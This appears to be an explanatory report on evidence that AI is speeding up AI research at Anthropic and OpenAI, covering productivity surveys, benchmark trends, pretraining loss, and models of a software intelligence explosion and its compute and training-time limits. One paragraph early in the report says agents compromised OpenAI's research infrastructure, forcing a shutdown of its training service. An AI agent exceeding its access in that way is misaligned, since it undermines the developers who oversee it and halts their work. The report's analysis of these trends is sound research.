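The share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues take these figures from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Favaro and Wright published at Anthropic in September. The rise began while Anthropic's best model was still unreleased. But the share depends on how the company divides up its work. The tasks that AI systems can complete with so little supervision are probably easier than the rest, and they may contribute less than a quarter of the progress.

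OpenAI measures how long its agents run. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the people's. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* puts the August figure at 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight hours of human labour, with many agents running at once. The figure counts a day an agent spends on a dead end the same as a day that produces an important improvement. It also combines all of OpenAI's coding agents, so it doesn't show how much of the work unreleased models did.

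The agents still need a good deal of help, both with high-level planning, which makes up very little of their output, and with other work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This excludes tasks the agents failed despite help.

Changes in how OpenAI's researchers work are some evidence of AI's contribution. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, although the company's compute had also grown a lot.

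Agents can also slow research down, and counts of code and agent hours don't reflect this. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

### The claim of a fourfold gain

These figures describe activity, but it is much harder to tell how much it speeds up research. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

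The safety organisation Redwood Research pointed out in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fourfold gain could mean very different things. An employee might mean that this week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. A much stronger claim is that AI helps the company as much as if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. Redwood Research's low-confidence guess for the gain in this stronger sense was about 1.55 times.

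Even a true fourfold gain in labour would not make AI progress four times as fast, because research also depends on compute. Redwood Research suggests this rough formula for the speed of research:

research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

With the same compute, staff who work four times as fast produce research about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes two-thirds of AI progress to such research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast. By the same formula, its own guess of a 1.55-fold labour gain would speed up progress by only about 18%. The formula's exponents are also guesses. If the labour exponent were 0.3 or 0.7, both of which Redwood Research finds somewhat plausible, a fourfold labour gain would make progress about 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast.

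Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it observed. Redwood Research thought a gain of about 5.3 times would be enough. It also complained that the poll was almost the only direct public evidence about how much a model that outsiders could not test was speeding up progress.

METR has other reasons to distrust such polls. When it reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the results provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because of how Anthropic framed the questions. From February to April 2026, METR ran a larger survey of 349 technical workers at many organisations. The median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates were that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on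 the question. METR attributes the gap to people using AI for tasks that are now quick but were never very important, such as making an interactive dashboard for their data.

Even the lower numbers may be too high. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed. METR's staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the new survey. The survey's sample also may not be representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

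### From lines of code to research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. His simplest model treats research output as

Y = c^β × o^(1−β),

where c is the amount of code, o is the amount of everything else researchers do, and β is the share of their time they used to spend coding. If β is one-half and AI has not sped up the other work at all, eight times as much code produces √8, or about 2.8 times as much research.

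Kwa shows that this answer barely changes across a wide range of assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work. If extra code were nearly useless without more ideas to go with it, sensible researchers would have written eight times as much of it only if coding had become so fast that it left them far more time for everything else. Whether the gain came from the extra code or the extra time, their total output would have risen by a similar amount.

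The argument assumes that the new lines are worth as much as the old ones and that researchers use their time sensibly, and neither is certain. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. When Kwa corrects for wordiness and assumes that AI speeds up important code less, the estimate falls to about 2. His central estimate is 2.5, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

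A reader of Kwa's post reported that AI let people test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before. If AI research is similar, faster coding would help researchers reject bad ideas sooner but wouldn't give them better ones. That would still be useful, since most ideas fail, but the gain would depend on how many ideas they have left to test.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

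If AI is speeding up research, the models should be improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to check this. METR had access to Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Most participants judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

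According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement found that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or its current models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

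METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. Other causes are plausible. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration across the industry in three of the four measures it examined, and it coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Developers had begun to use more reinforcement learning and to let models think for longer, so a new training method could explain that speed-up without AI doing much of the research.

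If METR's guess is right, AI alone has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. Redwood Research's formula would then imply that Anthropic's labour had become nearly four times as fast, far more than Redwood Research guessed for Mythos Preview in the spring. Anthropic had better models by October, which could explain part of the difference. But the calculation combines several guesses, so it shows only that the spring and autumn estimates are hard to reconcile without a large change in between.

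In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D is a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models of July 15 had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its judgement.

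### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The other main evidence of acceleration comes from OpenAI's base models, before reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss (average −log p penalty) of 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

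Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives the correct next fragment rises by about 2% a year at the first rate and about 17% at the second.

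The timing of the break fits the spread of research agents, but *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, argues for a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. On this account, a model known as Spud, which appeared around the time of the break, combined two years of ordinary human research with compute that OpenAI had been unable to use well. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

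This explanation seems at least as likely as acceleration by AI, and both could be partly true. Gains from progress that OpenAI had stored up should run out after a few models, whereas gains from better research agents should last or grow. The data after the break cover less than a year, which is too short to tell the two apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself expects a burst of advances in training algorithms, with help from AI, as early as 2027.

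Loss also misses much of what makes models useful for research. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A developer could therefore build much better research agents with no change in its loss curve, or improve its loss without making its agents much better at research.

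### Judged as employees

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure. One way around this is to give models real work and judge the results as an employer would. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

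Epoch AI's tasks involve studying the AI industry, whereas AI companies need agents that can write training code and run experiments, work that is easier to check automatically. A model could fall short as an analyst and still be very useful for building its successor. Developers may also use different versions for their own research than the ones they release. But the result shows that a model can lead on benchmarks and still produce work that an employer would not accept from its staff.

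### What people still do

People at both companies wrote the goals and scoring rules for the experiments in which agents did best, and they still make the main judgements about what to pursue and what to believe. This kind of judgement, which researchers often call "taste", is hard to train because there is no answer key. A program can check at once whether code runs, but it may take years to find out whether an unusual idea was worth pursuing, and even experienced scientists often guess wrong.

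Researchers disagree about how serious an obstacle this is. For *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 people at AI companies and universities. Of the 21 who gave a clear view, 12 expected current scaling trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers. Many of the doubters thought AI would first need a breakthrough in an area such as memory, creativity or taste. Sixteen of the 25 expressed scepticism at some point that the process would be "recursive", with each improvement leading to further ones.

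People at the companies tended to be more confident than academics. They had seen unreleased systems exceed expectations, but people who believe in the technology are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have reason to impress investors. Field interviewed few people, and he finished before AI systems reached some of the milestones they had named, such as top performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

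Field also asked what companies would do with models that could carry out AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, four expected the models to become public products, half expected companies to keep their most capable models internal, and the rest expected a mixture, such as selling a smaller model trained to imitate the best one. These answers predict what companies will want to do, and the respondents may not know whether their employers could afford to do it.

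Anthropic argues that progress will speed up even if models never become good at choosing research directions, because major new ideas are years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents now do well. If people only choose directions, each person can direct far more work. This is plausible up to a point, but Anthropic already has more ideas than it can pursue, and its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Someone still has to choose among the ideas, though the company's own staff can do that without releasing a model.

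Researchers' judgement may suffer as they do less of the work themselves, because they usually learn what to trust by running experiments and finding out why they fail. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore".

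## When gains compound: returns to research and generation time

If AI systems took over the rest of this work, including the judgement that people still supply, progress could speed up with each new system, or slow down even though each system was better than the last. The outcome depends on whether the systems' contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of finding new improvements, and on how long each round takes.

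### The growth equation

Most models of this process start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Applied to AI, it reads

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, which researchers usually measure by how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If next year's methods get the same result with a third of the compute, A has tripled. E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is how fast A rises.

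Lambda (λ) measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Jones expected λ to be no higher than 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Beta (β) measures how fast new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, raising A from 100 to 200 takes a hundred times as much work as raising it from 1 to 2.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. With a constant number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises, so progress slows. To keep the rate steady, labour has to grow fast enough that E^λ rises in proportion to A^β, so A grows λ/β times as fast as E. That ratio is r, the returns to research effort. If r is 1.5 and a field's research labour grows by 2% a year, its technology improves by about 3% a year.

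Full automation changes the equation because labour no longer depends on hiring. If A measures how cheaply a developer can run its models, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is then proportional to A, so E = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate becomes

c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ.

This rate rises with A exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when r is above 1. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, progress slows.

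The letter r can cause confusion because Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, the whole exponent of A in the automated version of the equation, rather than for λ/β. Each quantity is above 1 exactly when the other is, but their values usually differ.

Human population growth is an older example of r above 1. More people had more ideas about farming, which let the land support still more people. According to Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. The acceleration then ended, contrary to the 1960 model that Thorstad cites.

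### Ten times as fast in 17 months

Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01 in the automated equation, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software progress now takes to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6.

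For progress to become ten times as fast, A has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings, which take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

Most of the speed-up comes late. At today's pace, nine doublings would take about 40 months, so progress over the whole period is only about 2.4 times faster. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks. If the pattern continued without limit, all the remaining doublings would fit into roughly the next two months, and A would be infinite by month 19. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects them to hold that far.

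Now suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so r is 0.7. Each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. The same nine doublings take almost nine years, and by the end progress has fallen to about 15% of its starting pace.

Both calculations start at today's pace, but replacing people with AI systems could change that pace at once. If progress became ten times as fast on the first day, then even with r at 0.7, A would double more than nine times in the first year, which is about three and a half years of progress at today's pace. By the end of the year, progress would be only about 1.4 times as fast as it is now. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a forum note with a similar result. Its model, also with r at 0.7 and no additional compute, produced 3.5 years of progress in the first year. An r below 1 therefore rules out lasting acceleration, but it still allows a burst in which years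 of progress happen within months.

### How many researchers one company could run

The size of any initial jump depends partly on how many automated researchers a developer could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In a test on AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million automated researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ.

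The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models. It also counts all of the company's inference compute, so running this many researchers would leave none to serve customers.

The growth equation gives unrealistic results for a jump of this size. If 20 million AI researchers replaced 2,000 people, labour would increase ten-thousandfold. With λ at 1.40, progress would be about 400,000 times as fast, and A would double every 30 seconds. No developer could train or test a new model in that time. Chan and colleagues avoid this result by starting their calculation at today's pace.

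Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that Jones's equation goes wrong because he wrote it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, and it sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

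Adding more researchers may also not make up for a lack of ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. The assumption that E is proportional to A is exact only when A measures the cost of running a model of fixed ability. If A measures the cost of training, progress produces a better researcher instead of more copies of the same one, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. If a few brilliant systems can do what no number of mediocre ones could, the standard model underestimates the feedback.

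### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for effort. Their central estimates ranged from about 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

The estimates of r are very uncertain. For language models, the 90% credible interval, the range that should contain r with 90% probability if the model is right, ran from 1.07 to 3.21. In the other two areas, the intervals were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r there could easily be above or below 1.

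Papers are a crude measure of research, so Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI's own inputs since the release of ChatGPT. The company's compute spending had grown at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85. Weighting compute at two-thirds, its approximate share of the research budget, gives a combined rate of about 1.15. Software efficiency had grown at about 1.1, roughly tripling every year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

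That result depends heavily on the assumed pace of software progress. In February 2026, Ho wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that his best guess was now a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. With the same growth in OpenAI's inputs, a tenfold improvement raises r to about 2.0, while a twofold improvement gives 0.6 and a fiftyfold improvement gives 3.4.

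These estimates may be too high for several reasons. Training compute grew quickly over the same period, and some methods work much better in large training runs. In one comparison that Ho cites, switching from an older type of neural network to a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at a small scale and 26 at a scale thirty times larger. When r is estimated, gains like these that came from more compute can be wrongly credited to researchers. Research also needs compute for experiments, and when Ho and Whitfill made a simple adjustment for this, all their estimates fell by two-thirds, to below 1.

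Other problems could make the estimates of r too low. AI companies borrow ideas from universities, where research staff and computing capacity have probably grown more slowly. Counting that work would lower the measured growth in effort and so raise r. Most estimates also leave out improvements in post-training and scaffolds. Ho doesn't rule out a software-driven explosion, but he thinks it is less likely than he did before he examined the evidence, mainly because of the dependence on compute.

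The separate values of λ and β are even less reliable than their ratio. Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. They hope the ratio is still about right. But the calculation by Chan and colleagues depends on the difference between λ and β as well as the ratio. Halving both leaves r unchanged but increases the time it takes for progress to become ten times as fast from 17 months to about 32.

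### The threshold before full automation

An r above 1 is enough for acceleration only if AI systems do all the research and nothing else holds them back. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also applies while people and AI systems work together. Let s be the percentage by which research effort rises when A rises by 1%, with compute and the number of human researchers held constant. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

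r × s > 1.

When labour is proportional to A, s equals 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1. People still do much of the work, so s is probably below 1, and r would have to be correspondingly higher to meet the condition.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate s in two parts, first how much a gain in software efficiency raises a model's capabilities, and then how much those capabilities add to research. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Judging from past models, a 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. They take r to be 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. The condition then holds if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the condition to hold,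 switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If AI has since made research staff four times as productive, as Anthropic's poll suggested, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. Redwood Research's lower guess of 1.55 times implies about 3% per point.

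An average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would average about 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. But they may have set r too high for current conditions. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing faster than software efficiency, each unit of effort is producing less.

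This condition doesn't include customers. Cunningham and colleagues also have a broader model in which revenue from customers pays for more compute and data, and this extra feedback makes acceleration easier to reach.

### Ord's theorem

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped produce the next one. In practice, gains arrive in steps, because someone has to train a model, install a new tool or build a chip before it can contribute. Ord calls the time one cycle of the loop takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite.

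Growth can depend heavily on whether feedback is continuous or arrives in steps. Suppose A starts at 1 and rises at a rate of A² a year. If the feedback is continuous, A becomes infinite after one year. If the feedback arrives only at the end of each year, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42 and 1,806 after the next three. This is still much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date.

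Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement for growth in steps. A becomes infinite in finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity, if and only if

1. the generation times add up to a finite total, and
2. the gains in A add up to infinity.

To prove this, suppose the generation times add up to four years. Every round then finishes within four years. If the gains add up to infinity, A passes any given level after a finite number of rounds, and therefore within the four years. If the generation times instead add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains can't make A infinite. If the gains have a finite total, A can never exceed its starting value plus that total, even with infinitely many rounds.

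Both conditions must hold. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, and no amount of improvement per round can produce a singularity. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and gains of only 1/n in the nth round are enough. So a singularity depends much more on shortening the rounds than on making each one more productive.

### A shrinking cycle and a fixed one

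The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a cycle that meets both conditions in 1985. Suppose computer speed doubles every two years, and AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. After the first doubling, the AI systems themselves run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

In Solomonoff's series, computers would become infinitely fast by the end of the fourth year. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes. No one could design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in two minutes, so the series must stop matching reality well before the fourth year ends.

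By contrast, a developer that always needs three months to produce a successor can complete only 16 rounds in four years. If every round doubles A, growth is ordinary exponential growth, and the total gain is about 65,000-fold. If the first round doubles A, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and so on, growth is faster than exponential. The time A takes to double would then shrink towards zero, but the developer would still complete only 16 rounds, each with a finite gain. This is why Ord warns against using doubling time to predict a singularity.

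The same reasoning changes the calculation by Chan and colleagues. By the ninth doubling, A doubles in two weeks in their equation, but a full training run can take three months or more. The table shows A as a multiple of its starting value under three sets of assumptions. The second column uses their figures. The third uses the same equation but lets the AI workforce benefit from progress only every three months, when a new model is ready. The last column uses the earlier example with r at 0.7.

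| Months after full automation | r = 1.39, continuous feedback | r = 1.39, three-month cycles | r = 0.7, continuous feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 13 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 1,900 | 18 | 8.9 |
| 24 | Infinite since month 19 | 110 | 15 |
| 30 | Infinite since month 19 | 1,900 | 22 |

With three-month cycles, there is no singularity, and the explosion is delayed but not prevented. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 27 months instead of 17. After a year, the last two columns are almost identical, although progress is accelerating in one and slowing down in the other. An observer who saw only how far A had risen in that year could not tell which was happening.

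Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth leads to a singularity, because that depends on the whole future course of the process. Even if monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and continued in that pattern, it would not become infinite at any date. He suggests that governments consider requiring leading developers to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

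### Faster than exponential, but finite

Assuming three-month cycles is too simple, because developers can improve scaffolds and find cheaper ways to run agents without waiting for a new model. The actual outcome would probably fall between the second and third columns.

Ord doubts that the fastest loops alone can sustain an explosion. Redesigning a scaffold may take seconds, but a frozen model limits the gains. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. A commenter on the forum post *Full automation of AI R&D probably yields a large speed-up* similarly argues that if language models gain deep skills only through training, very fast reasoning might not speed up progress much, because the current model can reason only with the skills it already has.

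Developers could also shorten training itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that more efficient algorithms could progressively speed up experiments and training runs. If each generation halved the time needed to train the next, runs of 3 months, 6 weeks, 3 weeks and so on would add up to six months. But a developer that uses all of an efficiency gain to finish training sooner can't also use it to train a more capable model. Ord expects generation times to reach some minimum. Even if that minimum were one second, only a finite number of generations could happen before any given date.

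This is why Ord considers faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity the default. In the usual continuous equation, with A raised to a fixed power, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. When improvement comes in steps, growth can be faster than exponential because each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last, or because rounds get shorter for a while. A singularity requires rounds to become arbitrarily short, which is a much stronger condition.

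In one plausible course that Ord sketches, human researchers set the pace at first and progress is roughly exponential. As AI systems take over, generation times fall and growth accelerates. When generation times can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, until progress approaches some ceiling. The lack of a singularity would be little comfort in the middle of this process, since even a steady tenfold speedup would bring a decade's worth of progress every year.

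### What release does to generation time

Because a chain of successors needs only internal use, the generation time includes a wait for release only if the developer chooses to wait.

Such a wait could greatly reduce the total gain. If a developer with a three-month cycle waited to use each model in its research until outsiders had access, and this took six weeks, as it did with Mythos Preview, each cycle would last four and a half months. The developer would finish only ten rounds in four years instead of 16. If each round doubled A, the total gain would be about 1,000-fold instead of 65,000-fold. Mythos Preview's delay did not slow the cycle this way, because Anthropic's staff were already using the model. Release can still affect the cycle indirectly, by using chips and staff time or by bringing in money for more of both.

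A delay before internal use is different, because it lengthens every cycle whether or not the developer releases anything. If every generation needed a 24-hour review like Mythos Preview's before it could work on the next, Ord's theorem would rule out a singularity, since there could be at most 365 generations in a year. But for a developer with a three-month cycle, the day would slow progress by only about 1%.

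## Limits from compute, data, training time and tasks that resist automation

The growth equation treats labour as the only input to research. Research also needs chips for experiments, training data and time for training runs to finish, and people may still have to do some of the tasks. Some of these limits would lengthen each cycle of an internal loop and so delay an explosion. Others would cap the speed of research however many AI researchers a company ran, so progress could jump once but could not keep accelerating.

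### Compute for experiments

Suppose a developer automates its research and has 100 times as much labour but the same chips. The additional researchers could design experiments more carefully, discard weak ideas sooner and learn more from small tests. But if every promising idea needs a large test, most of the researchers would be waiting for chips. The elasticity of substitution, sigma (σ), measures how easily labour can replace compute. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs uses about σ% more compute per worker.

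If compute K and labour L count equally, a standard formula for total research effort is

effort = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

At σ = 1 this becomes the square root of K × L, and at σ = 0 it becomes the smaller of K and L. If K and L both start at 1, effort also starts at 1. The table shows how effort changes when only labour increases.

| Sigma | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
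|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No maximum |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No maximum |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When sigma is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits total effort, however much labour is added. The limit may still be high. At a sigma of 0.9 it would be 512 times the starting effort, so a company could get a very large one-time jump before compute limited further gains.

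Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion would require if the stock of chips stayed fixed. If sigma is above 1, r must exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If sigma is exactly 1, r must be higher because labour is only part of research, and with the equal weights used here it must exceed 2. If sigma is below 1, ideas would have to become easier to find as software improved. A constant human staff could then set off an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

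Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This suggests that compute and staff are good substitutes, with an estimated elasticity of substitution (sigma) of 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version that counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that useful experiments must grow with the company's largest training runs. Because those runs grew quickly, the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. Labour apparently could not replace the experiments. The estimate of sigma was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

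The disagreement is therefore about how large an experiment must be to be useful. If a company's research chips can run ten near-frontier experiments a year, better algorithms do not raise that number, because they make the experiments and the frontier run more efficient by the same factor. The same chips could run 10,000 experiments a year at a thousandth of the scale, but if useful experiments always had to be that fraction of the frontier run, the number would still stay fixed while the AI workforce grew. The limit loosens only if researchers learn to predict large runs from experiments at ever smaller fractions of their scale, or find improvements that need fewer experiments.

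The data cannot settle this, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. The near-frontier estimate is especially sensitive to this assumption, since a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. When Whitfill and Wu priced compute differently, the estimate from raw compute fell from 2.58 to 0.89.

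Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest better tests. A company could randomly give its teams different amounts of labour and compute. More cheaply, it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Researchers already predict the results of large training runs from small ones, but these predictions can be wrong. In 2020, an influential set of experiments led developers to put too much of their compute into larger models and too little into more training text. The recommended mix worked well at the small scales tested but got steadily worse at larger ones. Researchers published a correction two years later.

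*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats this correction as one of two algorithmic advances whose benefit depends on scale. The study tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed innovations from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most single innovations had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the innovations tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to transformers, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for innovations they did not test still gave a total factor of less than 100.

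However, the advantage of transformers grew with compute. When Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the training budgets of 2023, switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text gave another 3.7-fold gain. Together, these changes made up 88% of the total gain the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything after 2023.

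If future advances are similar, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could not benefit from an algorithm that helps only in training runs larger than its chips can support. It might never even discover such an algorithm, which could look worse than existing methods in every test the developer could run.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the equation C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips.

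They also give a reason to doubt this. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their growing compute gave them a reason to look for them. AI systems working with a fixed amount of compute might find algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. This is plausible but untested. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is only about 50% a year. Many researchers had little reason to concentrate on small runs, but those at universities often had no choice.

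### Training time and research in parallel

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for training runs to finish. Chan and colleagues consider these runs, which can take three months or more, the most significant of the slow steps in AI research, but they found no direct evidence of how much the runs would slow an explosion.

The best available analysis is a simulation in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its publisher, Forethought, labels a rough research note. It compares a software intelligence explosion in which developers must train each generation from scratch with one in which they need not. If the first training run lasts 100 days, the explosion in the simulation takes about three times as long with retraining, and more than ten months except under very extreme assumptions. If the first run lasts 30 days,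 it takes about twice as long with retraining, and usually more than seven months.

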